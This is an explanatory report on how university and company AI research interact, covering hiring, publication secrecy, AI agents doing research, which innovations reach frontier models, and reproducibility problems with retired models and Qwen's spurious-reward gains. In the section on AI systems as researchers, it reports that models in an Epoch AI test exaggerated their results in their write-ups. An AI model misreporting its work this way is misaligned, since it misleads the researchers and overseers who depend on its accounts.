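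The team studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, and focused on those who did not already work at one of the six firms. Accepted authors had better scores and different careers from rejected ones, so a simple comparison would be unfair. The team therefore estimated each person's chance of acceptance, *p*, from the referees' scores and the person's background, and gave each rejected author a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). For example, a rejected author with an 80% chance counts as four people, and one with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person. After this weighting, the two groups had the same typical referee score, education and job history. The team then compared how their careers changed after the decision.

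Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years. It was about 2 points for people already in academic jobs. Among students and postdocs, acceptance led men to jobs at the six firms but not to tenure-track posts. For women, it raised the chance of a tenure-track post by about 7 points within two years and had no lasting effect on moves to the firms.

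This is strong evidence that large firms use academic publications to find people, often before those people have started an academic career. However, the accepted papers still had higher average scores after the weighting, by 0.38 points on a ten-point scale, so some of the effect could come from the firms recognising better work.

Miserocchi and colleagues then compared the publications of researchers who joined the six firms with those of researchers who took tenure-track jobs, for five years before and after the move. Before the move, those who joined the firms had published more, especially in AI. Five years after it, their annual output had fallen by about 57% relative to the comparison group. AI papers fell by 46% and other computer science papers by 65%.

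From this they estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record because researchers chose the six firms over universities, along with 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn that it could be too high if researchers wrote unusually many papers to attract a job offer, since their output would have dropped anyway, or too low if their output was on course to keep rising.

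The loss of papers may also partly reflect who chose to join companies, since those people might have published less as professors too. The six firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of the data predate the boom in language models, so the present loss could be quite different. Publishing fewer papers also doesn't always mean doing less research. Miserocchi and colleagues cite another study in which researchers who moved to industry filed nearly six times as many patents, and their own data show that people who joined the six firms became more likely to write a highly cited AI paper.

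Public research output fell more in neighbouring fields, particularly databases, robotics, security and the study of how people use computers. The decline in security research may matter most for safety, because people who could have tested AI companies' systems from outside now work for large technology firms.

### What companies have stopped publishing

Companies have decided not to publish some of their research. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, citing competition and safety. Three years earlier, it had published GPT-3's size and described its training data.

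Google, which had published the Transformer and BERT, also became more careful about publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former employees described this as a way to protect the company's competitive position. A person close to DeepMind said the changes helped researchers, who had been frustrated by spending time on papers the company would never approve, and that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year.

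Anthropic has cited safety as a reason for not publishing capability research, but secrecy also protects a company's commercial advantage, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Safety is a more convincing reason to withhold a method that would make models stronger than to withhold basic facts like the number of parameters, which would help a rival only a little.

Public statistics on large language models have become less useful as leading companies disclose less. Stanford HAI notes that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, largely because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer report theirs. Researchers' estimates of the computing used in training have continued to rise, so the published counts alone could wrongly suggest that models have stopped growing.

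Although companies now publish less of their research, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published detailed papers on leading open-weight models, and closed developers still publish a good deal of safety research. Academics have lost the most access to the methods used to build the strongest closed models, and those methods are also the hardest to rediscover without a company's computing power.

### AI systems as researchers

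Companies are also giving research tasks to their own models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

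A doubling in seven months is very fast, but the figure depends on which tasks people hand over. Staff probably keep the work they expect an agent to get wrong. They may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed at least one human intervention.

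Agents can do more work without producing proportionally more science. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI rose along with the use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and reached a record in August. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the company's computing power had also grown substantially, which makes it hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

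*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, teaches a model using its own earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The best result, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 15% as much improvement as the human technique, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 managed 2%. Both models exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human technique, even though they had already seen it.

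OpenAI's figures and Epoch AI's test are compatible. An agent can tell whether it is monitoring a training run properly because the run either crashes or doesn't. Choosing a promising idea is harder because the agent may not learn for days whether the choice was good. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies with unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

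Epoch AI's test covered only one technique, and newer models have since appeared, but they have some of the same weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work in November, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

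This division of work may not last long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of public models that the abilities needed for AI research and development are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The field has no settled list of the tasks AI research involves. Epoch AI has proposed a list of more than sixty, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI can automate it, and calls it a first attempt.

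For now, agents could make outside ideas more valuable to companies. Agents are well suited to searches like the one for the right learning rate, which delayed DPO, because each attempt produces a score. If agents can implement and tune a published method in a day, a company could try methods from hundreds of papers that its engineers would once have ignored, and the ideas would be scarcer than the labour needed to test them.

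If agents also learn to invent methods, companies will need fewer ideas from outside, at least for capability research, where researchers can usually judge a method by its score. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Academics would probably keep their advantage longest on questions that have no agreed score, such as whether a test of honesty really measures honesty. They would also have more results to check, especially if agents keep exaggerating them.

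Academics can use agents too, but they will find it hard to afford as many. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000. At $23,000 a day, one person's usage would match the cost of Olmo 3's entire training run in about 120 days. Universities usually have to pay list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models.

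## How much of a deployed model comes from university research

FlashAttention and DPO both went from a university into leading models, but two successes don't show how often this happens. Tracing the published methods used in a finished model is more informative. Barnett, who works at MIRI, did this for the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to learn whether limits on computing power would slow the invention of better methods. Barnett's list therefore gives each innovation's date and sector, and how much computing power it took.

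### Thirty-six innovations in two models

Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations and universities produced seven. Four entries show the range:

| Innovation | Sector | Paper | Model | Delay | Operations in the paper's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | University | November 2017 | Llama 3 | 6.7 years | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| RMSNorm | University | October 2019 | Llama 3 | 4.8 years | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
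| ZeRO | Company | October 2019 | Llama 3 | 4.8 years | Negligible |
| Multi-token prediction | Company | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8 months | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

AdamW is an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. RMSNorm keeps the numbers in a model's vectors within a steady range. ZeRO saves memory by dividing among the chips data that each would otherwise store in full. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one.

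An H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40% of that speed and $2 per chip-hour, the computing for the RMSNorm experiments would cost about $190 today, and the computing for the multi-token prediction experiments about $535,000. Half of the 36 innovations, including six of the seven from universities, took fewer than 10<sup>21</sup> operations each, which would cost less than about $1,400.

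Some of these experiments used little computing in total but still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO's needed the equivalent of 50 H100s, and those for a 2021 method of splitting up training needed the equivalent of about 480. The figures also leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computing, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will take 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly as many as the entire pre-training run of Olmo 3.

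The median delay between an innovation's paper and the model's technical report was about 3.4 years for Llama 3 and 2.4 years for DeepSeek-V3. Developers had often adopted a method well before the report, because Llama 3 inherited many of its parts from earlier Llama models. The delays for university work varied widely. The Llama 3 report came out two months after a university-led paper on finishing pre-training with high-quality data, while the DeepSeek-V3 report came out almost 11 years after a 2014 paper on a chip-programming technique.

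The publication dates also support the view that companies have taken over from universities. Universities produced four of the ten innovations published before 2020, but only three of the 26 published since. Part of the drop occurs because developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3. Without those five, the universities' recent share is three of 21, which is still low, though a few papers could change it.

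Universities account for a larger share of the methods than of the finished models. Liang and colleagues found that companies produced 25 leading language and vision models in 2022, while universities produced two. Around 2012, universities produced most such models.

An earlier count, *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), is much less useful for judging universities. It identified 26 innovations in the ten largest well-documented language models of the time, and found that developers had adopted Google's innovations 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. Because the study was about companies, it left out innovations whose authors all worked at universities, such as Adam, the optimizer that AdamW improved on. Its counts can therefore be used to compare companies with each other, but not with universities.

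Even Barnett's count probably understates what universities contributed, because it assigns each innovation to the sector of the paper that introduced or adapted it. The Transformer counts as Google's, although attention came from universities in Bremen and Montreal. Mixture-of-experts appears only as DeepSeek's 2024 version, so its university origins aren't counted. The list also covers only pre-training, so it excludes university work on later stages of training, such as DPO.

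### Most published changes do not transfer

By 2021, developers had adopted few of the many changes that researchers had proposed to the Transformer. To find out why, Narang, Fedus and colleagues rebuilt dozens of them in one Google codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Their co-authors included Raffel, who defends academic work that companies don't use.

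The researchers started with a 223-million-parameter Transformer and changed one thing at a time. As far as possible, they gave each version either the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation as the original. They trained each version on web text, then fine-tuned it for language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and separately trained each version to translate English into German. They kept the training settings the same for nearly every version because they thought a really useful change should work without special tuning.

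Most of the changes did not help. SwiGLU, a small change to the network that processes each token after attention, was one of the exceptions. It multiplies two transformed copies of the token's vector, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. SwiGLU cut perplexity from 6.28 to 5.98 with almost no loss of speed. RMSNorm cut it to 6.18 and made training about 5% faster. A mixture-of-experts version reached 5.96 with nearly three times as many parameters but only slightly more computation.

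To explain the failures, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, and none matched the ordinary Transformer. They concluded that many changes probably work only in the code or on the tasks they were developed for.

The study doesn't show that academic ideas fail more often than company ones. Google's own Evolved Transformer did badly, for example, while RMSNorm came from a university. Google's ideas may also have had an advantage, since several of the successful changes were developed in the codebase the study used, and Noam Shazeer, who introduced SwiGLU and helped revive mixture-of-experts, co-wrote the study. But developers outside Google later made similar choices. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU and RMSNorm, and DeepSeek-V3 uses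 mixture-of-experts.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the experiment with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They trained a standard 1.2-billion-parameter model and 19 modified versions of it on the same 23 billion tokens, then compared their average scores on 12 standard tests. They trained the standard model three times to see how much its score varied by chance.

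Of the 19 versions tested, six scored better than the standard model by more than the usual variation, six scored worse, and seven showed no clear difference. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless change will look significant (1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup>). Only two improvements remained significant after a correction for this. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, which makes attention ignore tokens with low weights, raised the average score by only about 0.9 percentage points.

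The results at 3 billion parameters were more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. All seven promising versions that finished training beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Their ranking changed a good deal from the smaller test, so that test was better at showing whether an idea would help than which would help most. Some of the ideas that failed may also not have had a fair test. HyperConnections, for example, had worked in a much larger model, but Zhao and colleagues had to leave out part of its design to fit their code.

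Researchers have found a similar pattern for optimizers, where AdamW, a university method from 2017, has proved hard to beat. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that many apparent advantages over AdamW vanished once each one was properly tuned. At 1.2 billion parameters, training with the best alternatives was only 1.1 times as fast as with AdamW, and their advantage shrank as models grew. Newer comparisons cited in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) are more favourable to matrix-based optimizers such as Muon, which adjust a whole table of parameters together instead of each number separately.

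A company can have good reason to ignore most new papers on model design, because it can expect most of the changes they propose to fail in its own system, and checking each one takes time and chips. This supports the complaint that much academic work is irrelevant to frontier models, but the complaint applies to companies' papers too.

### Two changes account for most of the gain

Barnett's count gives the Transformer and a minor memory trick the same weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how much computing each change saved, to find out which mattered most. If an old method needs ten times as many operations as a new one to reach the same performance, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 10.

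For most changes, they found much the same gain in small and large models. But if a new method also makes better use of extra computing, its gain grows with scale. Suppose that with C operations, the avoidable part of a model's error is AC<sup>−a</sup> under the old method and BC<sup>−b</sup> under the new one. Finding the number of operations at which the new method matches the old one gives a gain of

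$$f(C)=\left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b}C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If b is larger, the gain keeps growing as developers spend more on computing.

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, the main recurrent networks before the Transformer, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They then extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023:

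- Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain.
- Balancing model size and training data better gave a 3.7-fold gain. DeepMind had shown in 2022 that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.
- The other changes they included gave a 2.6-fold gain together.

Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about 3,360 before rounding. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. The Transformer's share is log 352 / log 3,360, or 72%, and the two largest changes together account for 88%.

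This is bad news for universities because both changes came from companies. It also gives some support to Pachocki's argument that progress depends on computing power. At small scale, better methods may have produced only a 20-fold gain over the decade, less than the roughly 32-fold gain expected from better chips. A university group that tests an idea on small models could miss most of the idea's value and abandon it.

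But an idea that is useful at large scale can still be cheap to invent. The Transformer was the biggest advance on Barnett's list and one of the cheapest to demonstrate. The experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or around $56 of computing at the prices used above. Earlier failed attempts would add to that cost.

The estimate of 3,360 is rough because it extends a trend from very small models to budgets thousands of times larger. A slightly different slope would change the total a lot, although the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25%. They ran no experiments on training data, which may partly explain why an earlier study found a 22,000-fold gain. They also found that combining changes in small models produced a 7.9-fold gain, instead of the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying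 their separate results. A paper can therefore report a real improvement that mostly disappears when a developer combines it with other recent improvements.

### Scale, shared progress and company methods

Even if companies invent most of the important methods, outsiders can benefit when they are published. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate progress that everyone shares from advantages that belong to one company. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

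For a model with score y, trained with C operations, their equation is

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\beta_0+\beta\log_{10}C+\text{period}+\text{developer}+\text{remainder}$$

The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term what one company does consistently better or worse, and the remainder whatever is particular to a single model. The estimate of β was 0.789, so ten times as much computing would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Being released in the last part of the study rather than the first added 0.692, which is equivalent to multiplying computing by 10<sup>0.692/0.789</sup>, or about 7.5. Shared progress therefore let developers reach the same score with about 7.5 times less computing.

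Scale mattered much more at the frontier, where it explained 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. The best model at the start of the study was Meta's Llama 2, at 30.2%, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 84.6%. This is a rise of about 2.5 in the equation's units. Extra computing contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company advantages 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3.

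Company methods made more difference to small models. Major developers cut the computing needed for a modest score about 50-fold, and shared progress and company advantages contributed roughly equally. Microsoft appeared to use computing about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. These advantages may come from better data or from training a small model on a larger model's answers, not only from secret inventions. The equation doesn't count the computing that went into the larger model.

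The split between shared and company progress also doesn't separate university work from company work, because shared progress includes Google's published methods, and a company's private advantage could include a university method that it tuned unusually well. Nearly all the models were already Transformers, so the 7.5-fold gain doesn't measure the value of the Transformer itself.

A larger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how much computing they use, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside guesses for many closed models. Scale remained the main factor when they excluded the models with guessed figures, but those included some of the most important models. They estimated advantages for OpenAI and Anthropic too, but with so much uncertainty that the true advantages could be zero.

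Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since given a very different account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities and that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude were typically too high. If outside estimates for other closed models are also too high, Mertens and colleagues may have credited scale with gains that came from better methods. Their study also covers a different period from Kaplan's account and excludes reasoning models, which have been central to progress since 2024. Kaplan's account is little encouragement for universities, however, because companies can keep their better algorithms private.

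### How far companies have outgrown universities

There is strong evidence that companies now lead in pre-training methods. They produced most of the recent innovations in two leading models and the two changes that appear to have saved the most computing. But universities still contribute. Three university innovations from 2022 to 2024 were in Llama 3 by July 2024, and developers still rely on older university work every time they train a model.

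Universities seem to do best when a company can test their ideas with little effort, as with FlashAttention and DPO. Companies are harder to persuade to adopt a new network design, because so many have failed to transfer. A safety test that is easy to run, or a post-training safety method, is therefore more likely to reach a product than a proposal to redesign the whole model, even if the redesign would make the model much safer.

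All of this depends on what developers choose to reveal, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are now two years old. Even evaluators with special access can't publish much about newer closed models. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It did so to avoid helping other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The same secrecy would hide any methods from university research used in Claude.

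## What happens when academic findings rest on commercial models

Companies' secrecy also causes problems for research that relies on their models. Researchers study commercial models and use them as tools, for example to label data or to grade other models' answers. But a closed model stays on its developer's computers, and the developer can change or withdraw it at any time, so researchers cannot count on keeping access to the version they used.

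In science as a whole, this is still a fairly small problem. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78% of the large pre-trained models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. But most of that use involved image-analysis models, and between 2020 and 2023 the use of closed models grew 423% a year, compared with 24% for open ones.

### How much language research uses closed models

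Language research depends much more on commercial models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Of the papers since 2023, 47.8% used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of all the papers that used such models, which means much of what the field has learned about language models is about one company's products.

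Developers have deprecated many of those models, meaning they have announced the models' retirement, and have already shut some down. Among the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from the three companies, 71.6% relied on at least one version that had since been deprecated, and 34.3% relied on at least one that had been shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down.

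To read so many papers, the team used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 to list the models used in each paper, excluding any that were only cited, and to quote the supporting passage each time. The team then matched the names to the retirement dates on the companies' websites. They checked 425 of the extracted models by hand and found that 94.6% were right. They also repeated the whole extraction with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which agreed with Gemma 96.7% of the time.

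Matching models to retirement dates is less certain. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. If a paper just said "GPT-4", the team used the retirement date of the whole product line, and it couldn't match vague names like "ChatGPT" to any date. Dong and colleagues therefore call their figures lower bounds. Leaving out the unmatched names does lower the count, but using one date for a whole line could raise it by including papers that used a version that still runs. The count also gives the same weight to a paper that compared GPT-4 with ten other models as to one that depended on GPT-4 for everything.

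A correct finding about a model, such as a 2023 report that GPT-4 passed a certain test, remains true after the model becomes unavailable. Dong and colleagues asked only whether anyone could rerun the original experiments, not whether the conclusions were right. If researchers published the model's answers, others can grade them again. They can also give the same test to newer models, which is often a better check on a general claim than repeating the original experiment. But they can't try new prompts on the old model to find out whether a surprising result came from a mistake in the setup. This matters most for findings about one particular model, such as evidence that a certain version deceived its testers, because testing a different model can't confirm them.

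### Trying to rerun the experiments

In practice, missing code and data are a bigger obstacle to reproduction than retired models. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, started with 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 had used OpenAI models, but only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and the team could run only five. They fully reproduced none of the five, though most of the results held up in two. Dong and colleagues misleadingly cite this as showing that none of 85 studies relying on OpenAI models could be fully reproduced, when 16 of the 85 didn't use OpenAI's models and the team could test only five.

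The worst mismatch was in a study of translating computer programs from one language to another, which reported that GPT-4 translated Python programs successfully 79.9% of the time. In 15 new runs, the typical success rate was about 52% and the highest was 56%. The study did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one. The difference could have come from the version, the surrounding software or an error in the first study, and nobody can now tell which. The results of a study of software for organising computer logs were reproduced much more closely, with 25 of 32 inside the range of the new runs.

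For 50 of the 85 papers, the code or data was missing or too incomplete to use. Retired models affected only five of the 18 more promising papers. One was text-davinci-003, which had also generated the training examples for Stanford's Alpaca. Of the 16 papers with a professional society's badge for reusable code, half had code that was incomplete, broken or poorly documented a year later. The team deliberately did not ask the original authors for help, which might have rescued some of the studies. Researchers could have prevented most of these failures themselves, whatever the companies did with their models.

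### Old models and claims about "AI"

A study can also go out of date while its model is still available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured this in 18,574 papers that tested language models on practical work in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. It scored the models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the tests, minus the score of the best model tested. For example, a paper that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) when the best available model was Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) would have a gap of 7.9 points.

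The median gap was 10.45 points, or roughly one generation of models, and it grew by about four points a year. But its size depends heavily on an assumption about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date, so for the others Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, it was 3.52. These papers may not be typical, because researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully. Still, the lower figures suggest that many researchers tested fairly good models and then took a long time to publish.

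The delay is part of the problem for readers. With no assumed delay, the median gap was 14.84 points, which is roughly how far behind the models were when the papers came out.

This matters more because researchers often generalize beyond the models they tested. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and such claims have become more common each year. Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on medical diagnosis without letting it reason at length or search the web. The researchers write in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. The full papers also often omit details that readers need. Among those that tested a model able to reason before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether the researchers had switched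 reasoning on.

Papers with negative conclusions about AI did not have significantly larger gaps than papers with positive ones, so critics do not seem to be choosing weak models to make AI look bad. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any study on a newer model, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. Claims that AI can't do something are probably the most likely to become outdated, since newer models can usually do more. Safety findings could become outdated in either direction, because an old flaw might be gone from a newer model or better hidden in it.

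### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so its developer can't take it away. But they can still generalize from a single company's model, as many did in 2025 when studying how to train models to reason.

The training method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which spread quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1. In RLVR, a model answers a question, usually in mathematics, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody has to compare answers by hand or train a reward model, so a university group can apply the method to a small open-weight model fairly cheaply.

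In GRPO, a popular version of RLVR, the model answers each question several times and the program compares the answers with one another. If answer *i* receives reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in four is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

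If the program ignores the answers and tosses a coin for each reward, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero, so the model should learn nothing about mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards and 24.1 when only wrong answers were rewarded.

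Random rewards did little for Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute's Olmo 2, and sometimes made them worse. This was a problem because Qwen had become the default model for academic research on RLVR. Shao and colleagues retested two recently published training methods and found that both worked consistently on Qwen but often produced no gain on other models. A researcher who tested a new kind of reward only on Qwen could easily have mistaken an effect specific to Qwen for a general finding about training.

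#### Habit, memory or something else

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were random.

A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tended to do, which for Qwen included a behavior associated with correct answers.

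In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed a simpler explanation, that Qwen's training data included the test questions (contamination). They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right final answer to 53.6%, without seeing the rest of the question. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a test released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

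Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Part of the original gain also seems to have come from how researchers measured the starting point. The base model did much worse when they put questions in Alibaba's official chat format, which it had not seen in pre-training, and much of the apparent improvement only brought it back to its score without the format.

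*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the same idea and suggests that random rewards push Qwen from reasoning towards retrieving stored answers. There is strong evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500, and this contamination explains why the gains shrank on newer tests. Shao and colleagues had already found that incorrect, random and other weak rewards changed Qwen's score on a 2025 mathematics competition by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

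The rival explanation is that random rewards can help any model that is already good enough. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reported gains on Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that clipping was too weak to explain them. They argued that a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so training on random rewards does it less harm and is more likely to help. The QwQ result is weak evidence against contamination because Alibaba's Qwen team makes QwQ as well. One of the six researchers works for Alibaba, which has an interest in the answer, and most of their tests used MATH-500. The Llama result is stronger evidence because Llama showed little sign of having memorised the test.

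An experiment on Olmo 2 suggests that neither explanation is complete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a checkpoint from the end of pre-training with a slightly later one, from after the Allen Institute had begun training on more selective data. They trained both on the same saved answers with the same random rewards, and tested them on newly generated problems. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9.

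Leaked test answers can't explain a gain on new problems, and the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain the difference between the checkpoints, because both received the same wrong answers. The later checkpoint may have already learned something useful, perhaps from practising similar problems in the selected data, that training made easier to use. But its results varied widely. Its 16 runs with the earlier checkpoint's answers gained only 4.5 points on average, although one rose from 13.5% to 80%.

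*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the cause of the gains from random rewards as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it is probably not the only way a model can benefit from random rewards.

Qwen's openness let university researchers retrain it, look for its hidden weaknesses and correct a misleading line of research without asking Alibaba. But Alibaba had not released the training data, so Wu and colleagues had to infer its contents from the model's ability to finish half-written questions. With Olmo 2, researchers had checkpoints from different stages of training and could see when the effect appeared.

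### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for researchers to report exactly which model they used. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that it would take about two sentences to give the most important details, which are the exact version, whether reasoning was on, and what kind of system the conclusions apply to. Dong and colleagues would add how the researchers accessed the model, its retirement date, what the work cost, and a plan for checking the results after the model is gone. The plan could be to publish the model's answers or to name an open-weight substitute and report its results as well. Reporting these details can't restore access to a retired model, and a version number helps only if the company doesn't change that version. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a fixed version's outputs, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has clearly shown how well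 this holds in practice.

Companies could keep old models available for longer, but the cost rises with the number of models they serve. A company might instead store a retired model's weights and occasionally load them for researchers, which would take far fewer chips than keeping the model running for everyone. Researchers would still need the company's permission, and might not get it for a study that could embarrass the company.

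Researchers don't need permission to use fully open models. They can keep the weights, search the training data and repeat an experiment years later. But someone has to fund these models, and even Olmo 3's final training run would cost millions of dollars. Experiments on them also can't show how the particular closed models that most people use behave. For example, studying Olmo is a poor way to find out whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice.

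Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that governments require every company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, use the same training data and learn from the large model's outputs. Outsiders could then study the analog's internals while the company kept the large model closed. All four authors work at Martian, an AI company.

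They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including $70,053 for 5,700 chip-hours of initial training. This estimate looks too low. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, 5,700 chip-hours would cover only about 170 billion tokens. Training the analog on 5.5 trillion tokens, as much text as Olmo 3, would take about 183,000 chip-hours and cost around $2.3 million at the hourly price they used, which is still a small part of the cost of a leading system.

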